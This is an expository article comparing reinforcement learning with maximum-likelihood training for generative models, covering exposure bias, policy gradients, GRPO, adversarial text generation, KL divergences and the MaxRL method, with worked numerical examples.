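# Reinforcement learning in place of likelihood training for generative models

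## Likelihood training and the agent view of generation

A generative model learns from examples, such as sentences, photographs or melodies, and produces new ones of the same kind. The usual way to train one is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the real examples. Reinforcement learning instead treats the model as an agent that builds an output step by step and receives a numerical reward for the result. Researchers often tie that reward to a further goal, such as a higher test score or answers that people prefer. In a smaller body of work, the reward measures only how closely the output resembles real data, and reinforcement learning replaces maximum likelihood.

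### Maximum likelihood, word by word

The theory assumes that an unknown probability distribution, $p_{\text{data}}$, produced the training examples. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) defines a generative model as a second distribution, $p_{\text{model}}$, that mimics the first, so that its samples look like real observations. Because $p_{\text{data}}$ is unknown, training relies on the examples. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) describes maximum likelihood as raising the model's probability at each training point, which lowers it elsewhere because probabilities must sum to one. With unlimited data and a model family that contains $p_{\text{data}}$, a perfect optimiser would recover $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly.

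For text, the model computes probabilities one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word; here each word counts as one. Take the sentence "I took a long walk", which Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues use in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). The chain rule of probability splits it into five predictions:

$$p(\text{I took a long walk}) = p(\text{I})\,p(\text{took}\mid\text{I})\,p(\text{a}\mid\text{I took})\,p(\text{long}\mid\text{I took a})\,p(\text{walk}\mid\text{I took a long})$$

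Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns it into a loss to minimise:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $w_t$ for the word at position $t$. This loss is called cross-entropy. Suppose the five probabilities are 0.1, 0.02, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.2 (invented numbers). The sentence then has probability 0.000006 and a loss of about 12.0, 3.9 of which comes from the worst prediction, "took" at 0.02. The network gives every word in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient on each score is the word's predicted probability, minus one if the word is correct. At the fourth position, training therefore raises the score of "long" with strength 0.95 and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to its predicted probability.

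During training, the model predicts "long" from the dataset's words "I took a", even if it would have written something else there. This method is called teacher forcing, and Franceschelli and Musolesi trace it to Williams and Zipser in 1989. It has a great practical advantage, since every position comes with a correct answer. But the model is trained only on real prefixes, and when it generates text it must continue its own, which may contain mistakes unlike anything in the data. Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch exposure bias.

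One remedy is to mix some of the model's own words into the prefixes during training, which Bengio and colleagues tried in 2015 under the name scheduled sampling. Ranzato and colleagues show that the reference word can then be the wrong target. If the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the fifth word of the reference is still "walk", so the loss teaches it to write "I took a walk walk". *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) also cites Huszár's argument that scheduled sampling is statistically inconsistent, meaning that it may not reach the true distribution even with unlimited data. Later variants are gentler. *VA-π* (2025), a method for models that generate images token by token, corrupts the real prefix with noise and keeps the true next token as the target.

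Researchers still disagree about how much damage exposure bias does. The pessimistic calculation, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, assumes that each token is wrong independently with probability $e$, so an output of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of one percent, this probability is 37 percent for 100 tokens and practically zero for 1,000. The result depends on the independence assumption. A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, uses its earlier output to generate each new token, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* points to evidence that error rates sometimes fall partway through a sequence.

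Measurements vary with the domain. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a considerable drop in every quality metric when a speech model read its own tokens instead of the true ones. The drop was larger when the model predicted several tokens in parallel at each step, since any one of them could be wrong. By contrast, *S²LMR* (2026), a system that retrieves passages from long documents in several hops, had exact-match scores within 0.04 of each other at the training length whether it was trained with teacher forcing or on its own noisy prefixes. On longer documents, the noisy-prefix version deteriorated faster.

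*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) studied a small multimodal model that had learned to copy a larger one. On 1,000 held-out examples with responses of more than 100 tokens, the accumulated divergence between the two models was greater on the small model's own prefixes than on real ones, and the difference widened with length. A running total would widen even if every token added the same small amount, so this is evidence that the small model copies the larger one less closely on its own prefixes, but not that its errors compound. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) is the most pessimistic, arguing that teacher forcing causes false confidence and ends in logical collapse. Part of its case is an upper bound on error that grows faster than linearly with length, but such a bound doesn't show how large the error actually is. For ordinary text, exposure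 bias now looks like a weaker reason to give up maximum likelihood than it did in 2015.

### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov et al., 2026) describes this as a Markov decision process, which has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. The agent's policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training changes the policy to raise the average total reward, but no one tells the agent which action is right. In Go, the only reward may be the win or loss at the end, so the learning method has to determine which moves contributed to it.

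Generation fits this scheme closely. The generator is the agent, the partial output is the state, and the next token, brushstroke or denoising step is the action. Bachman and Precup (2015), in *Data Generation as Sequential Decision Making*, gave an early general formulation. They showed that any model which sets its variables one after another is a policy in a decision process with a fixed number of steps, and that the distribution of the final state is exactly the model's distribution over outputs. One of their examples was an early diffusion model, a type of image generator that begins with random noise and removes it gradually. (The idea has older roots: Ranzato and colleagues credit Daumé and colleagues, in 2009, with recasting structured prediction as reinforcement learning.)

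Bachman and Precup described generation in agent terms but still used likelihood training. Their method was guided policy search, in which a guide policy sees the real example and produces a series of steps leading to it, while training pulls the main policy, which cannot see the example, toward the guide. This minimises an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. On a standard set of handwritten digits, their extended model scored 85.5 on that measure, where lower is better, against 87.4 for the model it extended. A model can therefore be described entirely as an agent and still be trained by likelihood, and training departs from likelihood when a reward is introduced.

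Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish three design choices: the agent, the dynamics that lead from one state to the next, and the reward. The table splits the dynamics into state, action and transition.

| | Text | Painting | Diffusion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Recurrent network or transformer | Network that places strokes | Denoising network |
| State | Tokens so far | Current canvas | Prompt, time step and current noisy image |
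| Action | Next token | Next brushstroke | One denoising step |
| Transition | Append the token | Draw the stroke on the canvas | Replace the image with the slightly cleaner one |
| Reward | Score for the finished text | Score for the canvas | Score for the final image |

For text, the transition is deterministic and known in advance. If the state is "I took a" and the action is "long", the next state is always "I took a long". A text generator therefore doesn't have to learn how its environment responds to its actions, as an agent controlling a robot does. All the randomness comes from the policy, so the probability of a whole episode is the same product of next-token probabilities that maximum likelihood uses. Switching to reinforcement learning changes the training signal but not the network.

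Another difference between painting and text affects whether reward training is worthwhile. A text dataset records every generation step, because the steps are the words. A dataset of finished paintings doesn't record the strokes, so it has no correct next stroke for a model that paints stroke by stroke to imitate, as likelihood training would require. Likelihood training is therefore an alternative to reward training for text, but may not be for painting.

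### The policy gradient

Let $y$ be a complete output and $R(y)$ its reward. The aim is to raise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,R(y).$$

The sum runs over every possible output, far too many to enumerate, and the parameters sit inside the distribution that produces the samples. A standard identity gets around both difficulties. Since the derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$, it follows that $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta\,\nabla\log p_\theta$, and so

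$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y)=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own samples, so we can estimate it from a few samples. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. It draws an output, finds the parameter change that would make each of the output's tokens more likely, and moves in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. It never differentiates $R$, so $R$ can be a human judgment, a compiler's message or the output of another network. A transition rule, even an unknown one, would also drop out of the derivation because it does not depend on $\theta$.

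The raw estimate is very noisy. Suppose a generator emits a single token, A or B, each with probability one half, and A earns a reward of 101 while B earns 100. If the only parameter is the score for A, the derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 when the sample is A and −0.5 when it is B. A single sample then gives an estimate of either +50.5 or −50. Their average, +0.25, is the correct gradient, but each estimate is far from it. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 leaves rewards of +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so either sample gives exactly +0.25.

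Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward does not bias the gradient estimate as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled action. The extra term, $b\sum_y p_\theta(y)\nabla\log p_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla\sum_y p_\theta(y)$, is zero because the probabilities sum to one. The baseline removes the part of the reward common to all samples, which does not help distinguish better samples from worse ones. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small regression to predict the average reward and used its prediction as the baseline. They also point out that the resulting update is the cross-entropy gradient with the sampled word in place of the correct one, multiplied by the reward minus the baseline, so an above-average reward raises the sampled word's probability and a below-average one lowers it.

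Many recent systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which computes its baseline from the samples themselves. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward, which takes substantial memory and computation. As Belomestny and colleagues describe it, GRPO draws $K$ outputs for the same prompt and weights each by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get weights of about +0.87, +0.87, −0.87 and −0.87. If all four get the same reward, the weights are zero and the prompt contributes nothing. The update then follows PPO, which clips the objective to limit the benefit of moving a token's probability far from its value at sampling time in one step. Because the mean includes the sample's own reward, subtracting it multiplies the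 expected gradient by $(K-1)/K$ without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias, and a later variant, Dr. GRPO, omits that step.

Reinforcement learning still needs a good starting policy. Ranzato and colleagues put the number of possible sentences at $W^T$, where the vocabulary $W$ is about 10,000 words and the length $T$ is 10 to 30. In a space that large, a random policy almost never produces anything worth rewarding, and they could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time. Their method, MIXER, begins with cross-entropy training, which effectively narrows the model's choice at each position from 10,000 words to roughly 50. It then introduces REINFORCE gradually, starting with the last two or three words of each sentence. However, Franceschelli and Musolesi report from earlier work that a pre-trained policy may keep shifting probability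 among tokens that were already likely and never explore the rest.

MIXER improved on cross-entropy training, raising a German–English translation score from 17.74 to 20.73 and a summarisation score from 13.01 to 16.22. But it changed both the prefixes and the reward. The model trained on prefixes it had generated itself, and the reward was the test metric, which counts overlapping word sequences between the output and a reference text. Scheduled sampling, which changes only the prefixes, scored 20.12 in translation but 12.18 in summarisation, below the cross-entropy score. Training on the model's own prefixes may therefore explain most of the translation gain but apparently none of the summarisation gain, where the choice of reward looks more important.

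### A classifier as the measure of resemblance

A reward for resemblance to real data needs a way to measure it, and the classic choice is a discriminator, a classifier that takes an output $x$ and returns the probability $D(x)$ that it is real rather than generated. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the discriminator and generator train against each other. The discriminator's updates raise $\log D(x)$ on real examples and $\log(1-D(x))$ on generated ones, while the generator's updates push its samples toward higher $D$. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is $D(x)=p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{model}}(x))$, so its output shows which samples the generator produces too often or too rarely. In the ideal game, the generator's distribution ends up equal to the data's and $D(x)=1/2$ everywhere. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial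 Intelligence* (2026) repeats a long-standing caveat that with neural networks the game is no longer convex for one player and concave for the other, so the classical convergence guarantees no longer apply. An image generator learns by backpropagation, which computes gradients by applying the chain rule repeatedly. The discriminator's output varies smoothly with each pixel, so its derivatives give the direction in which to shift that pixel. Text tokens are discrete choices from a list, and no word lies one hundredth of the way from "walk" to "stroll", so the chain rule can't be applied through the sampling step.

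Goodfellow remarked that a GAN's generator already learns by "a strange kind of reinforcement learning", because it never sees the training data and improves only through the discriminator's response to its samples. He called it strange because the generator receives the gradient of the reward as well as its value, and because the reward changes as the discriminator learns. When the generator outputs discrete tokens, this gradient is unavailable, but the policy gradient needs only the discriminator's score $D(y)$, and Yu and colleagues used it to train a text generator in SeqGAN. The reward still changes during training, which is unusual in reinforcement learning, where the rules of a game such as Go stay fixed however the player acts.

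### Generation without a specified objective

Franceschelli and Musolesi sort the applications of reinforcement learning to generative models by what the reward is for. In "mere generation", the reward, typically a discriminator's output, serves to approximate a given domain as closely as possible. In objective maximisation, the reward is a chosen, computable quantity, such as a translation metric, the solubility of a molecule or the file size of a compressed image. The third use covers qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as helpfulness. Here a separate model learns to predict people's preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. The last two uses address a criticism of likelihood training that Cao, Sheng and colleagues (2023) make in another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI*. They point out that people often want more from a model than a good fit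 to its data. For example, a chemist designing drugs wants molecules that are not in the dataset.

The abstract of the journal version, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2024, describes the first of these uses as "generation without specified objectives". Training still maximises a definite quantity, the expected reward, so the phrase is not literally true. It means that nobody has specified a property that outputs should have beyond looking as if they came from the data. If the generator already matched $p_{\text{data}}$ perfectly, an up-to-date discriminator would output one half for every sample and give no reason to change the generator. A reward for small image files, or for answers that people like, would still pull the model away from the data and toward whatever scores highest.

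In practice, the boundaries between these groups are not sharp. Franceschelli and Musolesi place CodeRL and PPOCoder under mere generation, although both systems reward a program for passing unit tests, which are small automatic checks that it works. They do so because correctness is essential to the domain, and code that does not run hardly counts as code. By the thought experiment, though, passing a unit test is an outside goal. Human programmers write plenty of code that fails its tests, so a model that matched their work perfectly could still gain reward by departing from it. The translation metric that Ranzato and colleagues used is also hard to classify. It falls under objective maximisation, but it measures overlap with a human translation, which is a crude form of resemblance. Some systems belong to both groups by design. ORGAN, for example, trains on the sum of a discriminator's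 score and chemical targets such as solubility.

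## How reward maximisation and likelihood differ as objectives

Likelihood training raises the probability of real examples, while the policy gradient raises the probability of the model's own samples, weighted by their reward. The reward determines whether the two methods produce the same model, and a generator with only three possible outputs is enough to illustrate how.

Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the real data and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the current model, so the model produces A too often and C too rarely. The model gives each output a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Each gradient below lists a training method's changes to the scores of A, B and C, in that order.

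### Likelihood and forward KL

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures the gap between two distributions by averaging the logarithm of their ratio. It is zero only when they are identical, and its value depends on which of them supplies the average. With $p^*$ for the data distribution and $p_\theta$ for the model's, the forward KL averages over the data:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_x p^*(x)\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_\theta(x)}=\sum_x p^*(x)\log p^*(x)-\sum_x p^*(x)\log p_\theta(x)$$

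The model appears only in the last term, the cross-entropy, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL by the same amount. In the example, the cross-entropy is 1.077 and the entropy of the data is 1.030, which is the lowest cross-entropy any model can reach. The forward KL is the difference, 0.047.

For each score, the gradient that raises the likelihood is the data probability minus the model's probability, which here gives (−0.1, 0, +0.1). Training lowers A's score, raises C's, leaves B's unchanged, and stops when the two distributions match.

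### A fixed reward

Suppose instead that, to encourage realism, we reward each output with its probability in the data, so A receives 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. With a softmax, the policy gradient for each score is the output's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward, which is 0.41 here. The gradient is therefore (+0.054, −0.033, −0.021). The model already produces A too often and C too rarely, and this update worsens both errors. Even if the model matched the data exactly, the gradient would be (+0.060, −0.024, −0.036), so training would pull it away from the data.

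This happens because expected reward is a weighted average of the individual rewards, so it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when all the probability is on A. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make the same point about language models. If one sequence has the highest reward, the optimal policy produces that sequence every time. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from poor exploration and a badly chosen reward, since it would occur even if the policy sampled every sequence during training and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite earlier reports of lost fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. The narrowing does less harm where a user wants a single good answer, such as one translation, though they note that even there the full distribution is useful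 for measuring the model's uncertainty.

### Entropy, reverse KL and a reference model

One way to prevent collapse is to reward variety as well. Entropy, $-\sum_x p_\theta(x)\log p_\theta(x)$, is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. If the reward is $\log p^*(x)$ and the objective also includes the model's entropy, the total is

$$\sum_x p_\theta(x)\log p^*(x)-\sum_x p_\theta(x)\log p_\theta(x)=-\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*).$$

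This is the negative reverse KL, which averages over the model's own samples. Its gradient in the example is about (−0.085, +0.012, +0.073). B rises slightly even though its probability already matches the data, because its effective reward, $\log(p^*/p_\theta)$, is zero, above the slightly negative average. The gradient is zero once the model matches the data, but the match depends on giving entropy exactly the right weight. With half that weight, the best model has probabilities proportional to the squares of the data probabilities, or about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

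Fine-tuning of language models usually replaces the entropy term with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, normally the model before fine-tuning. The objective and its optimum are

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, write $r$ as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ and combine the logarithms. The objective becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, the maximum comes where the divergence is zero, at $\pi=\pi^*$. KL-regularised reward training therefore minimises a reverse KL, but to a target that the reward and the reference define together. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this exponential form through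 statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that research on language models largely rediscovered it.

That target need not match the data distribution. If the current model is the reference and $p^*$ is the reward, the optimum is about (0.65, 0.27, 0.08) with $\beta=1$ and about (0.93, 0.06, 0.01) with $\beta=0.1$. The penalty limits the narrowing but does not reverse it. To reproduce the data distribution, the reward has to correct the reference's particular errors. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs such a reward, which is positive for outputs that the reference produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. In the example, with $\beta=1$, this reward is $\log(p^*/\pi_0)$, or (−0.18, 0, +0.69). Exponentiating it gives factors of 0.83, 1 and 2, which turn the reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into exactly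 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A fixed reward can therefore reproduce a distribution if the penalty stays in place, but designing that reward requires knowing in advance how the reference differs from the data.

Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates. Generative Distributional Control, which minimises the forward KL to a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to KL-regularised training. They conclude that KL-regularised training succeeds because it approximates a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. The comparison supports that explanation. Whether KL-regularised training should be called reinforcement learning matters less, since it is still usually done with policy gradients.

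### The reward that reproduces likelihood

A suitable reward turns the policy gradient into the likelihood gradient exactly. Let the reward be the ratio of the data probability to the model's probability. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\!\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\nabla\log p_\theta(x)\right]=\sum_x p_\theta(x)\frac{p^*(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\nabla\log p_\theta(x)=\sum_x p^*(x)\nabla\log p_\theta(x).$$

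The model's probability cancels, leaving an average over the data. The model must give some probability to everything in the data, or the ratio is undefined. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues state the identity in this form in *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (2019) and credit it to Che, Li and colleagues' *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017). In the example, the rewards are 0.83, 1 and 2, their average under the model is 1, and the gradient is (−0.1, 0, +0.1), the same as for likelihood.

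| Training signal | Reward for A, B, C | Gradient on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | none | −0.1, 0, +0.1 |
| $p^*/p_\theta$ | 0.83, 1, 2 | −0.1, 0, +0.1 |
| Fixed reward $p^*$ | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | +0.054, −0.033, −0.021 |
| Optimal discriminator's probability | 0.45, 0.50, 0.67 | −0.021, +0.003, +0.018 |
| $\log(p^*/p_\theta)$, for reverse KL | −0.18, 0, +0.69 | −0.085, +0.012, +0.073 |

In this identity, the average of the reward $p^*/p_\theta$ over the model's samples is $\sum_x p^*(x)$, which is always 1, so training cannot raise the expected reward. The gradient is nonzero only because each policy step treats the reward as a constant, even though it depends on the model.

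The table follows from a general rule. The policy gradient ascends an objective when the reward for each output is the objective's derivative with respect to that output's probability. For the log-likelihood, $\sum_x p^*\log p_\theta$, that derivative is $p^*/p_\theta$. For the negative reverse KL, it is $\log(p^*/p_\theta)$, apart from a constant that a baseline removes. The optimal discriminator's probability, $p^*/(p^*+p_\theta)$, is the derivative of $\sum_x p^*\log(p^*+p_\theta)$, and maximising that sum minimises the KL from the data to an even mixture of data and model. All these objectives have their optimum at the data distribution. The fixed reward $p^*$ corresponds to $\sum_x p_\theta\,p^*$, which is linear in the model's probabilities and so has its maximum at an extreme. Training on a fixed reward with no opposing term therefore narrows the model to the highest-scoring outputs,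 whereas a reward that changes with the model can make it match a distribution.

Even the good rewards in the table must be updated as the model changes. If training froze the ratios at 0.83, 1 and 2, or the discriminator's probabilities at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.67, the model would end up producing only C. The update is in the right direction only near the model for which the reward was computed. Adversarial training relies on updating the discriminator before the generator has changed much, and later experiments with language-model judges showed a collapse when the judge stayed frozen.

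Nobody knows $p^*$ for real text, but a discriminator $D$ can estimate its ratio to $p_\theta$, because $D/(1-D)=p^*/p_\theta$ when $D$ is optimal. Che and colleagues used this ratio to build a text generator, MaliGAN. They multiply the probabilities of a slightly older copy of the generator by $D/(1-D)$ to estimate the data distribution, then hold that estimate fixed while they reduce the forward KL from it to the current generator. The sample weights can become very large where $D$ is close to 1, so they divide each weight by the total for its batch. They also prove that, with many samples, the update still reduces the forward KL when the discriminator is imperfect, provided its output always lies between one half and the optimal value.

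They contrast this with the common practice of using $\log D$ as the reward and adding an entropy bonus, which amounts to minimising a reverse KL whose target changes whenever the discriminator does. They blame these changes for instability. The entropy bonus also biases the model. Once the model matches the data, the discriminator scores all outputs equally, so only the bonus still affects training, and it pushes the model toward producing every output equally often.

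*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a closely related correction to rewards in general. It divides the reward for each outcome by the model's probability of producing it, and the resulting policy produces outcomes in proportion to their original rewards. With $p^*$ as the reward, this is the likelihood identity again. According to the paper, a KL penalty only counteracts the collapse and needs careful tuning, whereas the division removes the cause.

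When real examples are available, there is little reason to estimate the likelihood gradient from the model's own samples, because the average is the same but the noise can be far worse. If the model produced C with probability 0.001, the reward for C would be 200, and a batch of 1,000 samples would contain C about once. In likelihood training, about one example in five would be C, always with a weight of one. The imbalance is extreme for whole sentences, because a weak generator may never produce most of the sentences in the data.

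De Masson d'Autume and colleagues conjecture that learning the reward could give an advantage over likelihood training. A discriminator may generalise to text that the dataset does not cover, and so give the generator a smoother signal than the examples alone. The identity cannot settle this, since it assumes a perfect reward. Later equivalence theorems give conditions under which learning a reward has no advantage.

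### Huszár's case against likelihood

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, minimising the forward KL and minimising the reverse KL give the same result. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, argues that likelihood is the wrong objective for generating realistic samples because real models don't meet these conditions, and minimising each divergence then produces different errors.

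Suppose we add to the example that one data item in 10,000 is a garbled version of C, and that the model can only give C and the garbled version equal probability. Minimising the forward KL gives each of them 0.1, so a tenth of the model's output is garbled. Giving C a very low probability would avoid this but raise the forward KL sharply. Minimising the reverse KL gives A about 0.62, B about 0.37, and C and the garbled version about half a percent each. The garbled outputs almost disappear, but so does C, which makes up a fifth of the data. Minimising the forward KL tends to produce a model that covers everything in the data but generates some implausible samples, whereas minimising the reverse KL avoids implausible samples but may lose real variety, which is one way mode collapse can arise.

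Huszár argues for reverse KL from a model of how people judge samples. He assumes that an output looks less natural the more it surprises the observer, and measures surprise as $-\log$ of the probability the observer assigns to the output. He also assumes that the observer has learned the true distribution, $p^*$. Minimising average surprise then means maximising the average of $\log p^*$ over the model's samples. On its own, this objective would select only the most likely output, so he adds the model's entropy to encourage diversity. Maximising the sum is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL.

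He does not propose training on the reverse KL directly, because a dataset is finite and any sentence outside it has an estimated probability of zero and a log-probability of minus infinity. He turns instead to adversarial training, which approximately minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average of two KLs, one from the data and one from the model, each measured to an even mixture of both. Changing the proportions of the mixture gives a family of divergences that approaches forward KL at one end and reverse KL at the other. In practice, this means changing the ratio of real to generated examples that the discriminator sees. According to his formulas, a discriminator that sees mostly generated examples pushes training toward likelihood, and one that sees mostly real examples pushes it toward reverse KL, although one sentence in the paper swaps the two.

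The argument clearly favours a reward averaged over the model's own samples, but its strength depends on how badly the model fits. A model that could distinguish C from its garbled version would lose nothing by likelihood training. The assumption about observers, which is also debatable, covers how natural each sample looks, and the argument adds the demand for diversity separately. Huszár limits his claim to models used only to produce samples, excluding uses such as compression and pre-training for other tasks.

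In the same paper, Huszár proves that scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own words into the training prefixes, is inconsistent. The proof considers sequences of two symbols. For example, suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally common in a dataset. When training replaces the first word with a sample from the model, the target is still the second word of the real example, so "Los" may appear with "York" as the correct continuation. The sampled word is independent of the real second word, so the best prediction after it is how often each word comes second, which is half "York" and half "Angeles".

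If training always replaces the first word, the optimal model produces "Los York" or "New Angeles" half the time. If training replaces the first word half the time, a quarter of the outputs are still wrong, however much data there is. Huszár concludes that scheduled sampling pushes a model to learn which words are common at each position and to ignore the words before them. The method nevertheless contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning contest, and Huszár speculates that it worked there because training stopped before reaching the optimum.

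### The likelihood of a correct answer

The choice between reward and likelihood also arises when the reward is an exact check of correctness. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) study tasks where an output earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. A language model solving a mathematics problem writes a reasoning trace first, and many traces can lead to the right answer. Let $p$ be the total probability the model assigns to those traces. Likelihood training on pairs of questions and answers would maximise the average of $\log p$, but computing $p$ would require a sum over every possible trace. Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, which maximises the average of $p$.

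The two objectives are related by a series:

$$\log p=-(1-p)-\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}-\frac{(1-p)^3}{3}-\cdots$$

The leading term is $p-1$, which has the same gradient as $p$, so ordinary reinforcement learning optimises only this term. The remaining terms concern pass@$k$, the probability of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts, since $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that all $k$ fail.

The gradients are related by $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$. If C is the only correct answer to a question, so that $p=0.1$, ordinary reinforcement learning gives the scores a gradient of (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09), and likelihood gives (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9), which is ten times as large. For a single question, the factor of $1/p$ changes only the step size, but when one network learns from many questions, it determines which of them dominate. If an easier question already has $p=0.9$, ordinary reinforcement learning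 pushes the correct answer's score up by 0.09 on both questions, while likelihood pushes it up by 0.9 on the hard one and 0.1 on the easy one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which weights the gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or 3.3 for both questions.

The new method, MaxRL, samples $N$ answers to each question and averages the policy gradient over only the correct ones. REINFORCE adds up the same terms but divides by $N$. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the expected value of their estimate is the gradient of the series cut off after $N$ terms. Extra samples therefore bring the objective closer to likelihood, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise. The practical version also subtracts the group's mean reward, which shortens the series by one term. It then divides by that mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With two correct answers in 16, each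 correct answer gets a weight of 7, against about 2.6 in GRPO.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) connects the log-probability of success, $\log p$, to forward KL. If we keep only the correct responses in the model's distribution over complete responses, each remaining probability grows by a factor of $1/p$, so the KL from this filtered distribution to the original model is $-\log p$. Maximising $\log p$ therefore minimises a forward KL in which the model's own correct responses replace the data. The target contains no outside examples of good reasoning, and the model learns nothing from traces it never samples.

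To test the theory, Tajwar and colleagues trained an image classifier from scratch, a task where exact likelihood training is possible. REINFORCE stayed near its initial success rate of about 0.1 percent. MaxRL approached the performance of cross-entropy training with 1,024 or more samples per image.

The main experiment trained the language models Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem and 1,000 training steps. It compared MaxRL with GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, MaxRL raised pass@$k$ above both the GRPO model and the original model. Its success rate on a single attempt was similar to GRPO's or better. When an exact checker could pick out a correct answer from many samples, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same success rate.

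Without a checker, the gains were less consistent. With its most frequent sampled answer as the final answer, the larger model scored 14 percent on the BeyondAIME benchmark, compared with 7 percent for GRPO. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it scored 26.7 percent, compared with 23.3 percent for GRPO, a difference of one problem.

Smaller models showed the effect on variety more clearly. After up to 50 passes through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with 360 million parameters solved 33.2 percent of test problems in one attempt with MaxRL and 29.3 percent with GRPO. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 83.4 and 48.8 percent. Adding an entropy bonus, which encourages variety in general, raised GRPO's 1,024-attempt figure only to 51.6 percent, so it did not substitute for MaxRL's change of weights. On mazes, the single-attempt success rate was 84.4 percent with MaxRL and 39.6 percent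 with GRPO.

The method applies only to right-or-wrong rewards, and a question on which every sample fails still contributes nothing. *SERA* (2026) calculates that, with 16 samples, this reduces the expected gradient to 79 percent of the likelihood gradient at $p=0.1$ and to only 14 percent at $p=0.01$, so it gives harder questions more samples. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains a model on problems the model generates, reports no large or consistent difference between the two ways of dividing, though its early runs were not a controlled comparison.

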